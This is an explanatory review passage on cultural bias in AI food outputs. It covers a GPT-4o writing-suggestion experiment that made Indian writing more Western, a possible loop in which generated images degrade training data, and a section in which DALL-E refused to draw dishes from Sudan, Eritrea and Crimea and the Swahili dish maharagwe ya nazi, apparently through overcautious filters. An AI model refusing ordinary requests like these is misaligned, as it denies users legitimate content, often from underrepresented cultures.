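Writing assistants can influence what people say about their own food without making any factual error, unlike food-logging apps, whose mistakes a user could in principle check. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all of whom had lived in their own country since birth.

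Each person wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, a favourite festival and a public figure they admired, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, the system fetched a suggestion of up to ten words, which the writer could accept with the Tab key or ignore. The model received the topic but no information about the writer.

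The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and calculated how similar every Indian text was to every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everyone did. A program trained to tell Indian from American texts was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them.

Some increase in similarity was likely, because the same model was writing part of everyone's text. About half of the characters in the Indian texts came from accepted suggestions. The researchers therefore also compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't. With suggestions, the Indian texts were still closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 0.03 on the similarity scale. American texts moved towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.01.

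So the Indian texts moved further, but the shift was small. The statistical tests also make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when the pairs come from only 118 people. These figures combine all four topics, so the size of the shift for food alone is unknown.

The evidence on food is mostly about what the model suggested. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did. If the suggestions had no effect, there would still be about a one in five chance that all three people who chose sushi were in that group. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Sushi is also an awkward example of Western bias because it is Japanese, and it may simply be a common answer in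 English text.

The researchers also compared descriptions of biryani. One person writing without suggestions described cooking it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices" and its aromatic rice. The researchers say that texts written with suggestions lacked details such as regional varieties, but the second description mentions Hyderabadi biryani. A few pairs of texts by different people are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how a description can become generic without containing a mistake.

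This study comes closest of these to measuring harm, because the researchers changed what people saw and recorded what they then wrote. Whether the effect on their writing was harmful depends partly on what the writers wanted. Indians with suggestions finished 35% faster, and some may have been happy with a plainer text. The experiment also doesn't link the suggestions to training data. When the researchers tried the system, it offered Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context, so the model could draw on information about Indian culture but didn't do so by default.

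### Dishes that an image generator refused to draw

Some users get no picture of the dish they ask for. When Magomere and colleagues tried to generate pictures of the dishes in their collection, DALL-E produced none for dishes from Sudan, Eritrea, the Virgin Islands or Crimea. It also produced none for *maharagwe ya nazi*, the bean dish whose name includes *nazi*, the Swahili word for coconut, which resembles an objectionable English word.

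These refusals suggest that a safety filter blocked the request or the result, and the researchers also suspect overcautious safety measures. A shortage of training pictures is a poor explanation, because an image model usually draws something even for an unfamiliar dish, as when one drew a bank for "banku". A filter that recognised Swahili might not block the request for beans.

The place names are harder to explain. The word "Virgin" could trigger a filter for sexual content, but "Eritrea" has no obvious problem like that. The researchers didn't vary the prompts to find the cause. A simple test would be to describe the same beans in English, and separately to request an ordinary street scene in Eritrea. If DALL-E drew the beans but not the street, the problem would be the dish's name in the first case and the country's name in the second.

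The refusals are anecdotal evidence, because the researchers don't report how many dishes or attempts they involved. They still matter for interpreting accuracy scores, because reviewers only judge the pictures a model produces. A model could refuse every Eritrean dish without lowering its score. DALL-E is also an old system, and a company can change a product's filters without releasing a new model, so current products may behave differently.

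### Whether generated pictures make the skew worse

Magomere and colleagues also describe a loop in which model outputs shape how people understand the world, which reinforces what the models have learned. With food, the worry is that people will post wrong pictures of a dish, developers will collect them as training data, and the next model will draw the dish even less accurately.

Rare dishes would be the most vulnerable. Suppose the web has 100 real photographs captioned "adalu" and people add 300 generated pictures of a vegetable stew under the same name. Three quarters of the examples would then be wrong. The same number of wrong pictures would make little difference to pizza, which has far more photographs. A quality filter might not help, because a filter that hasn't been trained to recognize adalu can't identify which pictures to discard.

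Reviewers have measured the first step and found that image models draw many African dishes wrongly. Evidence for the later steps is indirect. Participants in the writing experiment kept a lot of what a model suggested, but they wrote for researchers and didn't publish their texts. Anand and colleagues found that artificial food pictures can make a model worse. NutriVision's average error was 14.8% when they trained it on 115,000 computer-made examples before Nutrition5k, compared with 13.6% without those examples. But they had made the examples deliberately, with a procedural program, and the model was estimating nutrients, not recognising or drawing dishes.

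The loop might also be weak for the dishes that people worry about most. If few people ask for pictures of adalu, few wrong ones will reach the web, and people who know the dish may choose not to post a bad one. For now, the claim that generated pictures are deepening the skew in food data is conjecture. To test it, researchers could count the generated pictures captioned with particular dish names in successive web crawls. They could then train otherwise identical models with and without those pictures, and ask people who cook the dishes to judge the results.
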